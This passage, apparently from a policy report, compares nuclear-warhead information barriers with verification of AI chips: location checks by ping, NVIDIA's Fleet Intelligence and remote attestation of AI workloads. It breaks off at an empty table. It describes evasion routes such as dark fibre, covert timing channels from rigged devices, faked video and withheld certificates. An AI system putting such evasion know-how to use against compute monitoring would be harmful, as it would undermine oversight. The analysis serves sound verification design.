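The August 2000 demonstration went further because the Americans put a real US weapon component into the machine. They first measured unclassified plutonium with the results visible, then the component with only the indicator lights visible, and then, again in secure mode, an unclassified sample that the Russian visitors chose from those already measured. The United States had certified the system, so the demonstration was good evidence that a state could let foreigners watch such a measurement without giving up its secrets. It was weaker evidence on the other assurance, because the Americans only documented the system as if Russia were going to authenticate it. In 2014 MacArthur still described the demonstration as the only measurement of its kind ever performed.

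Russia then built its own instrument, the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma rays), to specifications that Russian and American experts had written together. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes three days of trials in June 2009 at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory. The AVNG had three lights, for the presence of plutonium, the isotope ratio and a mass above two kilograms. In secure mode it showed only the lights, while in open mode, used for unclassified objects, it also displayed the full measurements on an external screen.

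An open mode is useful only if the machine behaves identically in secure mode, and the designers used two computers to ensure this. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains that only the control computer received the signal showing which kind of container was inside. Data could pass from the measurement computer to the control computer but not back, so the measurement computer ran the same calculation for every object.

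The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area and watched each morning's work on video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, which appeared in the day's recording. They also telephoned to ask an operator to smile and wave at the camera, and they chose which plutonium source to measure next. On the last day the operators opened a door while the machine was in secure mode, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. The machine shut down as designed each time, and the correct lights came on for every plutonium measurement.

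This is fairly good evidence that the instrument worked, but weaker evidence that nobody had rigged it. Russia had made the reference sources and knew their exact composition, so their radiation could in principle have triggered a hidden switch without any signal from the control computer. The Americans also never had a copy to take apart. They knew the design from years of joint meetings, which helped, but the demonstration left out the random selection that their own laboratory recommended.

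The Next Generation Attribute Measurement System, which Los Alamos built between 2005 and 2008, tested a different idea, that the parties would more easily trust commercial products, which neither had designed. It ran standard analysis programs on a version of Windows XP. White concludes that off-the-shelf equipment made construction easier but authentication harder, because commercial products have many unneeded functions and rarely come with an open design. The team used a far simpler part, a single 8-bit microcontroller, for the comparison with the thresholds. Later researchers took simplicity further by building an instrument around a processor from the 1970s.

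Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to test whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in this work. Each built one prototype instrument to a common design. Before use, the inspectors could ask for any module to be replaced and examine the one removed. Afterwards, every module except the data processor could remain open to inspection. The prototypes detected cobalt-60 in a mock bomb so that the project could not spread weapons information.

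In exercises in 2008 and 2009, the two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state and British experts playing the inspectors. The inspectors asked to measure the bomb outside its container, arguing that this would prove nobody had switched it. The Norwegians suspected a trick and refused, and the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at its shape. The exercises showed a lot about how such negotiations run, but they did not test how well the process resisted cheating, because neither team tried to cheat.

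Other instruments got as far as trials. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) reports that Sandia tested an attribute system in 1999 at Pantex, the American warhead assembly plant. Lawrence Livermore National Lab's *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* describes a system that estimates plutonium mass and was used in an American–British exercise in 2011 and a measurement campaign in 2013–14.

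### Detectors that never hold the secret

All these barriers measure the secret information and then protect it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argued in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that this makes inspection systems more complex and harder to certify and authenticate. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

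Philippe, Glaser and colleagues use marbles to explain how an inspector can check that two items match without learning what is in them. The monitored party has two cups that it says hold the same number of marbles, X, which it wants to keep secret. It prepares two buckets and says that each already contains 100 − X marbles. The inspector decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both. If the party is telling the truth, each bucket holds 100, whatever X is. If the cups differ, there is at least an even chance that one bucket holds the wrong total. A party that cheated in every round would have a 97% chance of being caught within five rounds.

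In the warhead version, the cups are a reference warhead and the object under test, and the buckets are two sets of detectors. Each detector is a vial of gel in which a passing fast neutron can create a visible bubble. The monitored party secretly preloads each vial with enough bubbles that the preload plus the number expected from the reference warhead equals an agreed total, N. A vial behind a thick part of the warhead, where few neutrons get through, starts with many bubbles. The inspector chooses which set of vials goes with which object, and a neutron beam then shines through both objects. If the objects match, every vial ends up with about N bubbles and the image is blank.

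Random variation could still reveal information about the warhead. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the typical scatter is the square root of the average. If the preloads were exact numbers, the scatter in the final image would come only from neutrons that had passed through the warhead, and an inspector could use it to estimate how many had done so. The monitored party therefore gives the preloads Poisson scatter too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so every vial's total has an average of N and a scatter of √N, wherever the vial stood.

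*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014, presented the proposal with calculations of its power to detect missing material. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a working version, reported in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Matching objects gave the blank result, with a well-understood level of noise. They tested for differences with N set at 1,200 bubbles. At that count, the scatter in a single vial is about 35 bubbles, or 3%, so a smaller difference would be hard to see in any one vial. The researchers say they still need higher bubble counts, other neutron energies and trials with weapons-usable material.

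The main advantage for an inspector is that both sides can read the vials with their own tools after the measurement, because the vials contain no electronics to rig and a blank image holds no secret. However, the method compares an object with a template, so it depends on the reference warhead being genuine. Also, if the operators mix up the preloaded vials, the inspector may see a partial image of the secret object. The designers suggest adding a fail-safe against this.

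A later experiment, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, hides the secret differently, by putting a filter of undisclosed composition in the beam with the warhead. Inspectors can work out at most the combined mass and isotopes of the warhead and filter, which sets an upper limit for the warhead. A filter with one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make that limit too high to reveal anything useful.

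### How much a yes or a no reveals

An inspector learns something even from a single light, and information theory measures how much in bits. A result that the inspector thought beforehand had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a result that the inspector was almost certain of carries almost none.

If an inspector is 99% sure that the light will be green, a green light carries log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits of information, and a red light carries log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. On average, the light carries 0.99 × 0.014 + 0.01 × 6.6, or about 0.08 bits.

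| Inspector's prior belief in green | Green light | Red light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.0 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.014 bits | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 bits | 10.0 bits | 0.01 bits |

These figures are upper limits on what the light can disclose about any secret, as long as nothing else about the device varies with that secret. A monitored party that complies gives away very little if the inspector already expects it to comply. The main risk is a false alarm, which carries a lot of information and is likely to bring demands for more. The Trilateral Initiative ended without settling what should happen after an anomaly.

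The thresholds must stay fixed, because a series of yes/no answers could otherwise reveal the mass. If an inspector could reset the mass threshold before each measurement, every answer would halve the range of possible masses. Ten measurements would narrow a range of four kilograms to about four grams.

Bits of output do not show which secrets are at risk, and barrier designers long worked from rules of thumb. Bonin and colleagues complain that the field has no equivalent of miles per gallon for comparing barriers. Their Sandia co-authors propose one in a companion paper. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, start from the ideal, which is that the inspector's beliefs about the secret X should be the same after seeing the output Y as before. For a particular output y, they measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

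D = Σₓ p(x|y) · log₂ [ p(x|y) / p(x) ]

Here p(x) is the probability the inspector assigns to a possible value x of the secret before the measurement, and p(x|y) is the probability after seeing output y. If the secret is one of two equally likely materials and the light makes the inspector 90% sure of one of them, D is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. Averaging D over all possible outputs, weighted by their probability, gives the expected leak.

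The monitored party can't know what the inspector believes, so the Sandia team searches all possible prior beliefs for the one that makes the expected leak largest, and rates the barrier by that leak. The two parties can calculate this worst-case figure together from the design and from tests on harmless objects.

In the team's simulated example, a genuine item contains caesium-137 and a secret second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. A light shows "Valid" if the gamma count falls within a set range. With a fairly wide range, the light could leak nearly 0.8 bits out of a possible one bit about the second isotope, even though it shows only whether the item is genuine. For example, an inspector who already believes that a genuine item would contain cobalt and a fake would contain yttrium learns the isotope when the light comes on.

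Narrowing the range cut the leak to very little, and the team considers this a reasonable design for their example. But the published count rates imply that a range that narrow would reject a genuine item nearly half the time, a serious drawback when every red light may start a dispute. A design that accepted two separate ranges, one for each isotope, leaked a lot at every setting.

### Why no treaty uses them

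None of these instruments has become a routine part of a treaty, largely for political reasons. The Trilateral Initiative's working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from verifying the material. But the United States wanted to submit whole pits, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first, and new governments in both countries lost interest. No later treaty has required inspectors to measure a warhead, so no government has had to accept the risks of using a real information barrier.

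According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, nobody has fully worked out an optimal protocol despite decades of research. Some specialists would avoid radiation measurements altogether. In 2022, a team demonstrated a system that tracks warheads through cryptographic commitments to their records. At the demonstration, the team's leader called radiation detection too expensive and intrusive (Brown, 2023, *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System*).

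### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The nuclear instruments succeeded, as far as they did, because they were designed to answer one fixed question about an object that hardly changes. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concludes that a joint project needs a tightly limited problem and that partners cannot design a general measuring system together. The AVNG team had to measure only three attributes of one material, and it agreed from the start that it needed an information barrier. The work still took so long that many of the people involved were replaced.

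Inspectors of computing work would not have the stable target that nuclear inspectors have. The same AI chips can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. If a treaty limited training above a certain size, developers might find a way to get the same result with many smaller runs. The parties would then have to renegotiate what inspectors may check and analyze what sensitive information each new check would give away.

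Firmware updates make AI chips harder to certify. The equipment in the 2000 demonstration ran from read-only chips, so the code that the Americans certified was the code that measured the weapon component. The code on AI chips is not fixed, and each firmware update needs a new inspection. The Trilateral Initiative's experts thought that a state might need up to 18 months to review equipment that the IAEA had built, and a chip maker could not wait that long to fix a security flaw.

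Leaks can also add up more in AI monitoring, because a warhead may need only a few measurements in its life, while a monitoring device in a data centre would send messages for years. If a rigged device could hide one bit a day by sending its daily report slightly early or late, it could smuggle out a 256-bit encryption key in less than nine months. Monitored parties therefore need a limit on the total information a device can send over its lifetime, as well as on each message.

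Finally, the nuclear instruments were separate from the warheads, whereas in usage attestation the chip that does the secret work also produces the evidence. The monitoring party could not expect to take such a chip home afterwards, for the same reason that nobody would release a barrier that had just measured a warhead. But random selection before use would be easier than it was for the weapons laboratories, which had to build every spare instrument specially. Chip factories make identical units by the hundred thousand, so both parties could take some of them apart.

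## Checking a chip's location without mapping its owner's facilities

Checking a chip's location should be easier than checking a warhead, because inspectors have only one question to answer and can answer it without learning the chip's secrets. Export-control officials badly want to know where chips are. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Even a law-abiding owner may object, because repeating the check for every chip could give a foreign government an up-to-date list of a country's data centres and their size.

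### How a ping limits the distance

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared the available methods and recommended measuring delay. A later design document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and breaks the process into steps. An exchange with one landmark server goes roughly like this:

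1. The owner sets its firewall to allow traffic to and from the landmark, and the chip opens an encrypted connection.
2. The landmark sends a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the landmark checks the signature and records the round-trip time.
3. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, which has the least network congestion in it.
4. The landmark converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

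Light in fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round trip allows 100 km of distance. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio and laser links through the air are faster, at nearly 300,000 km per second, but they would only raise the limit to 600 km.

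The chip may be much closer than 400 km, because cables bend, routers queue traffic and the chip takes time to sign. If signing takes one millisecond, the circle's radius grows by 100 km. The landmark can safely subtract that millisecond only if nobody can make the chip sign faster.

Most AI chips cannot handle the network exchange themselves, so the server's main processor does it for them. That processor must only pass on signed messages. If it held a copy of the chip's signing key, it could answer in Singapore on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and so could anyone else who extracted the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware instead, and they re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests. However, the owner could never change such a fingerprint, whereas a chip maker can issue a new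 key.

### Slow replies and false alarms

A reply can be delayed, but it cannot travel faster than light, so a chip can be made to look farther away than it is but not nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close, but little can be inferred from a slow one.

If a chip in Kuala Lumpur has an internet provider that routes its traffic through Tokyo, its reply might reach the Singapore landmark after 80 milliseconds, which is consistent with Kuala Lumpur, Shenzhen and most of Asia. A smuggler hiding a chip's position could produce the same reading by sending the traffic on a detour. The system should report such a reading as "not confirmed" and never as "violation".

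The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if its readings are consistently suspicious. This helps with temporary congestion but not with a route that is always indirect, since the innocent chip in Kuala Lumpur would produce the same suspicious reading every day. Its owner would need a landmark closer to the chip, a more direct connection or some other way to prove where the chip is.

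The same document proposes a calibration that makes the circles smaller. Landmarks ping each other across known distances and record the delays. The system then sets the maximum distance for each delay so that about 95% of the observations fall within it. These limits are tighter because real traffic rarely gets close to the speed of light in fibre, but about one measurement in twenty will put the limit too low. With five landmarks and independent errors, there is a 23% chance that at least one circle excludes the chip's true position.

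A cheat could also exploit calibration by connecting a chip through dark fibre, which is spare cable that a user can lease and run privately, without the congestion and routing of the public internet. The chip would reply faster than the calibration predicts and so look nearer than it is. But dark fibre can't beat the physical limit, so the parties should base any formal finding on that limit and use the calibrated estimate only to decide which chips to recheck. This would protect the owner from false alarms and the monitoring party from cheats who use dark fibre.

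Using the physical limit reduces precision somewhat. Researchers have reached an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar accuracy in the United States with 450. IAPS gives an accuracy range of about 10 to 1,000 km for such methods. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen, but not which side of a nearby border it is on.

Both documents discuss chips that slow down or stop working when a location check fails. The later one proposes waiting to impose this penalty until thorough testing has shown the system to be accurate and secure. Imposing it earlier would penalize honest owners with poor internet connections as well as smugglers.

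### What the owner still gives away

A check that never calculates a position still discloses other facts about the owner.

| What the owner discloses | How it comes out | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identities | Each signature matches one public key, which a registry can link to a buyer | Intelligence agencies tracing which ministry or company received a shipment |
| Number of chips | The operator counts the different keys | Rival governments and competitors estimating computing power |
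| Uptime | A chip answers only when it is on and connected | Military planners judging whether an attack worked, or competitors noticing a failure |
| Network addresses | Replies come from an internet address | Hackers looking for a way in, or anyone able to link the address to a building |
| Ownership changes | Owners report resales and retired chips | Competitors, or officials looking for new grounds to restrict a buyer |

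The operator of the landmarks sees most of this, and its government and anyone who hacks it may see it too. In the later IAPS-inspired design, the first landmark a chip contacts shares the chip's address with other landmarks in range, so one compromised server could expose addresses across a region.

Some of the facts are harmless until someone combines them. A chip maker already knows from its sales records roughly how many chips a customer bought. If it also learns that 50,000 of them respond from one address and that they stopped responding on Tuesday night, it has information that would be useful to an enemy planning an air strike.

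### Design choices that limit the disclosure

GPS would disclose far more about a chip's position than pings. IAPS puts its usual accuracy at 3 to 100 metres, which is good enough to aim a missile. GPS is also a poor check, because equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals and real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Methods that use mobile masts or wifi routers are accurate to 50 to 500 metres in good conditions, but would typically need an antenna on the chip. Of these methods, pings disclose the least about position and are the hardest to fake.

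The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests adding authenticated satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, for data centres near the border of a restricted country. This would improve the monitoring party's evidence, but it would do so by giving that party the exact coordinates of sites that may already be especially exposed to attack. The owner of such a site may prefer more landmarks nearby or an occasional visit.

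An owner can also ask that the system establish only whether a chip is inside a permitted region. IAPS says its proposal would let owners make verifiable claims about a chip's approximate location without invasive, unilateral monitoring. But the uses it lists for regulators include finding a chip without knowing where it might be and detecting large clusters of active chips. The replies that support an owner's claims can also serve these uses. The monitoring party could locate a chip more precisely just by adding landmarks, with no change to the chip, because the area where several circles overlap is much smaller than any one circle. The owner should therefore set its firewall to let chips answer only landmarks that both parties have agreed on.

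The owner could go further and use delay to hide which site a chip is in. Suppose the rule is that a chip in Singapore or peninsular Malaysia must not be in China. The parties could agree that the owner's gateway will hold each reply until the round trip takes 12 milliseconds. That allows a distance of 1,200 km in fibre, or 1,800 km at the full speed of light, and neither distance from the landmark reaches mainland China or Hainan. The landmark would then measure the same delay for every site in the area. Nuclear inspectors' equipment can hide the strength of a radiation source in a similar way, by always counting for the same length of time.

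An owner could hide its sites' network addresses by sending all their replies through one gateway, so that the landmark sees a single address. The gateway can only add delay, so it can't help a distant chip pass.

The monitoring party would lose some useful evidence by accepting these measures. IAPS wants regulators to watch for changes in a chip's usual delay, which may mean someone has moved it, but padding hides such changes. A regional answer also fits some rules better than others. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that since November exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. A ping can show that a chip licensed for Singapore isn't in China, but it may not show that the chip isn't in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait. Regulators will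 ask for more precision as more licences specify a country instead of excluding one.

The parties have to decide who starts each check. If landmarks can contact the chips at will (a "pull" design), the owner must let them through its firewall, and the landmark operator can record when every chip is on. In a "push" design, the owner's side makes the connection and receives the random number in reply, so the owner doesn't have to let outsiders in. Avellar and Grunewald propose a compromise in which BIS periodically asks exporters or owners to start a ping to the nearest landmark. If owners had a few days to respond, the operator would learn little about uptime, but a smuggler would have more time to bring a chip back. Checking a random sample each time would also keep the operator from seeing every chip at once.

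Open client software lets the owner see what its own server sends, rather than guess what the encrypted messages contain. The monitoring party gives up little by opening the code, since the check depends on the key and the speed of light, not on secret code.

The operator needs some records to check a suspicious reading, but a long history of times and addresses would show how a country's computing power had grown and moved. A reasonable rule would be to delete raw times and addresses after a few weeks, keep the result for as long as the export licence lasts, and keep the raw data longer only if there is a dispute. The owner can't confirm that the operator has deleted anything, so it is safer to withhold data at the source by padding replies and using relays.

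### Who should run the servers

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, considers who should operate location checks from the monitoring party's side. CSET's researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria, and CSET recommends a central ping system with inspections to follow up leads.

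Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that they had simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. This is good evidence that pings are the better first check for export enforcement, but the comparison does not account for what each method discloses about honest owners.

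CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but says the methods have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". Estimates have risen since 2024, when IAPS thought a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The more recent estimate by Avellar and Grunewald includes millions of dollars a year for the landmarks alone.

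CSET recommends that companies start with whichever suitable method they prefer, and that BIS decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. A single body should then keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and report any that are elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants a BIS-certified third party to run the landmark and reporting servers.

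A chip maker has a conflict of interest because it makes money from the customers it would be checking. McGuire cites Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed became a certified NVIDIA cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a change of ownership, when it had no customers and no experience running data centres. NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the firm kept receiving chips from other NVIDIA customers. McGuire sees the case as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

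For a foreign owner, however, a third party certified by BIS solves only part of the problem. The operator would have no chips to sell, but it would depend on the US government for certification and might have to hand over its records. An owner afraid of attack would also be especially wary of CSET's central list of intended locations.

A more acceptable arrangement would divide the information. The landmark operator could see keys and addresses but not customers' names, while the registry could hold names and permitted regions but no addresses. Each would share only what was needed to decide whether a chip had passed. The owner could also receive a copy of every record about its chips. Two governments that distrusted each other could each run some of the landmarks, provided neither ran too many, because the method in the later *Location Verification for AI Chips* stays accurate even if a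 fraction of the landmarks are compromised.

### Cameras, visits and returned chips

Physical inspection gives the monitoring party good evidence but reveals the most about the owner's facilities. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company supplies an inventory and a plan of the racks in advance. Inspectors then compare serial numbers on a random sample of chips, check that the equipment works, and take photographs stamped with the time and location. BIS would store the photographs in a database. An owner could reasonably ask to keep the photographs on site, or at least to have the coordinates removed.

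Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm while inspectors looked at the replicas. Inspectors should therefore check identities against a list submitted beforehand and test whether the machines are running. Rehman adds that visits have to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move things before the inspectors arrive.

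Avellar and Grunewald propose two kinds of video inspection. Fixed cameras could watch the racks, as IAEA cameras watch nuclear material. Each camera would be in view of another, which would record any tampering, and a key in each camera's hardware would show which device made a recording. Laser scanners could detect movement around the racks, so a cheater would have to fool both the scanners and the cameras. Where fixed cameras are impractical, one of the owner's staff could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

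The main threat to video checks is AI software that can replace a live picture with a fake one in real time. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video as moderately effective, while Tavenner reports that CSET found video not secure enough to qualify. CSET's judgement is the safer one for a check against a capable state, because the owner controls the building and everything in front of the lens. Video also serves an honest owner poorly, because it shows a foreign auditor the inside of the data centre and provides weaker evidence than a ping. It is most useful for letting an owner clear up a false alarm without a visit.

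In Avellar and Grunewald's most unusual proposal, BIS would check chips without looking inside the owner's building. It would pick serial numbers at random and ask owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and return them. If 10% of an owner's chips were missing, a request for 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. If only 1% were missing, the chance would fall to 26%.

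The burden would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year at one American supercomputing centre. The deadline is less convincing as proof of location, because a cargo flight from southern China to Singapore takes only a few hours and a smuggler might get a chip back in time. Owners also have a good reason to object, since American agencies have tampered with hardware in transit before. A cautious ministry would not reinstall a chip that had spent two days in an embassy. The owner could insist on a neutral site, keep its own staff with the chip throughout, or exchange the chip for a new one of its own choosing.

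### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the largest working example of software that reports on chips after sale, and it now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That coverage greatly weakens the argument, made in May 2025 in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale.

The customer installs the service's program, called an agent, on each server with standard Linux tools, and NVIDIA (2026) publishes the code under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. Besides the readings on GPU health, the agent monitors:

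- each GPU's clock speed and memory
- the server's processor, memory, disk and network use
- drivers, high-speed network links and containers (the packages in which operators run software)

The data goes to a service hosted by NVIDIA, and the customer views it on a dashboard. According to TechSpot, the dashboard shows the physical location of GPUs and can display a whole fleet, a single site or an individual server.

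EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location by combining these readings with communication delays and other technical measurements. The signed identity check works only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can send readings but can't use the service to prove their identity. Their location estimates are easier to fake because the service relies on a program on the customer's server to report which GPUs are there.

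The customer still installs the service's agent, and NVIDIA can't do so remotely. But foreign neoclouds now have to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November that cloud providers had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners, so a provider that declines may lose NVIDIA as a supplier.

Fleet Intelligence compares well with the clean design on open code and on letting the owner's side start the connection, but it sends too much data. A location check needs only a signature and a time. This service also receives continuous readings of how hard each GPU is working, from which an observer could tell when a cluster is busy and perhaps when a large training run begins. NVIDIA also plans to gather anonymous data on faults across all its customers to train models that predict failures. The readings are useful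 to a customer who wants help with maintenance, but they do little for one who installs the agent only to satisfy an auditor. NVIDIA could answer much of this objection by offering a second agent that only checks location.

NVIDIA, the chip maker, operates the service, so the service also has the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid. An owner can read the agent's code but can't see what NVIDIA does with the data on its servers or how NVIDIA calculates a location.

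### How much of the targeting fear remains

With padded replies, a relay and a short list of landmarks, the monitoring party learns from a ping only that a chip is somewhere in an area of several million square kilometres, which is too large to help anyone plan an air strike. Outsiders can detect large data centres anyway, so a ping reveals almost nothing new about their position. The best version of the check therefore deals well with the specific fear that it would reveal where buildings are.

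Ping-based location checks protect small or secret sites less well. A military laboratory with a few hundred chips may be invisible from outside, and the first ping would disclose that the chips exist and are running. Governments will probably want to exempt such sites, which would give smugglers' customers a reason to call their own sites secret. A sampled check through a national gateway would help, because the monitoring party could confirm that chips were in the country without learning which site they were in, though it could still estimate how many chips there were.

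The protection also depends on the monitoring party not asking for more detailed location information by other means. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a file, and a street address in that file would reveal what the pings had concealed. The firmware update that adds the ping also needs its own inspection.

A chip's location is little evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Since 19 November exporters have also needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies in countries barred from buying the chips. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that Fleet Intelligence will help apply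 this rule too. A ping can't show who is renting a chip, so enforcing the rule will require evidence about customers and their work, which owners guard much more closely than an approximate location.

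## Usage attestation and the problem of who holds the root key

The monitoring party can find out what work a chip does by having the chip report it. Engineers call this remote attestation. A computer sends signed evidence of the software it is running, and someone elsewhere checks the evidence before trusting the machine. A bank's server, for example, might refuse to deal with a computer that can't provide this evidence. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the process in general terms for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

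### From switching on to a verdict

1. Measured start-up. When the chip powers on, it runs a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. This program hashes the next one before starting it, that one hashes the one after, and so on up to the operating system and the application.
2. Signed report. The monitoring party sends a fresh random number. The chip puts the number and the recorded hashes into a report and signs it with its attestation key.
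3. Certificate chain. The monitoring party has never seen this chip's key, so the chip also sends a certificate in which the maker vouches for it. The maker's root key stands behind that certificate, and the monitoring party needs only the public half of the root key.
4. Comparison. A checking program compares the hashes with a list of expected values, usually supplied by the maker, and gives a result that may be just yes or no.

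The chip keeps the hashes in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. If H is the hash function and m is the hash of the next program, each step computes

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where ‖ means joining two strings. If someone replaces an early program with a rigged one, the program before it has already added the rigged version's hash to the register. The rigged program can lie about everything that starts later, but it cannot remove the record of itself, so the final value will not match.

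The first program to run has no earlier program to measure it. It is part of the root of trust, which, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, produces no evidence about itself, so somebody has to vouch for it.

A report that passes and contains the right random number is evidence that genuine hardware started with the approved software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), how strong that evidence is depends partly on how much the checker trusts the hardware's maker.

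Proof that a machine started up correctly does not prove that it behaves correctly afterwards. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that attestation has traditionally covered the state of a machine, and proposes also checking whether an AI agent's actions stay within its assigned task. To show that approved firmware stays in place between reports, Baker and colleagues suggest either a hardware counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without that firmware, or queries at random times.

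### What attestation could prove about AI work

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that keeps code and data secret from the machine's operator and can sign statements about them. NVIDIA's H100 has one. Suppose a treaty requires certain AI models to pass a safety test. The two parties could write the test program together, record its hash, and then proceed as follows:

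1. The owner of the chips starts the program in a TEE in its own building. The chip's report contains the program's hash and a public key that the TEE has just generated.
2. The owner checks the report itself, then encrypts its model with that key, so that only the agreed program can read it.
3. The program runs the test and signs a message containing the word "pass" or "fail", the monitoring party's random number and a commitment to the model.
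4. The owner's network gateway lets out one message of the agreed length at the agreed time, and nothing else.

The monitoring party learns that an agreed program tested a model and that the model passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a similar use of trusted execution environments, in which only code that both parties approve can run and neither sees the other's secrets. The monitoring party also needs to know that the owner didn't test a harmless model and deploy another, so the deployed system would have to attest to the same commitment as the tested model. The owner should mix a secret random number into the commitment, because otherwise anyone could recognise a publicly available model from its hash.

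Training is harder to attest to. Baker and colleagues propose "workload certificates", in which a chip signs a statement that particular code and data produced a particular model. The owner would declare where in memory the model and training data are, and software on the chip would check the declaration. The software can't check only what enters and leaves the cluster, because a cheater could hide a forbidden model inside harmless-looking output. Identifying disguised models and data is an unsolved problem.

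An owner could also cheat by withholding a certificate. To make this detectable, chips could count the certificates they issue with a counter that can only increase. If the count is 212 and the owner produces 211, one is missing. The parties can also compare the chip-hours the certificates cover with the cluster's total capacity. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the certificates cover 6.9 million, the owner has to explain the other 300,000, which is enough for the whole cluster to have done 30 hours of undeclared work.

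Rules often limit the number of operations used to train a model, but operations are easy to count twice when thousands of chips exchange results. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 and sends it back, a simple running total on A would reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests sending a log with the data that lists each chip's total separately. Each chip keeps the highest figure it has received for every other chip, so the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes. It would also reveal how many chips worked on the model, so the owner should disclose only whether the sum is under the limit.

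Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on credible records of how a model was trained, and an early tool of this kind has been public since 2023. These tools depend on the chip maker's keys, as every TEE does.

### What the vendor could do with its keys

The vendor of an AI chip has five separate powers over its attestation.

| What the vendor controls | How it could be misused | What the owner would notice |
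|---|---|---|
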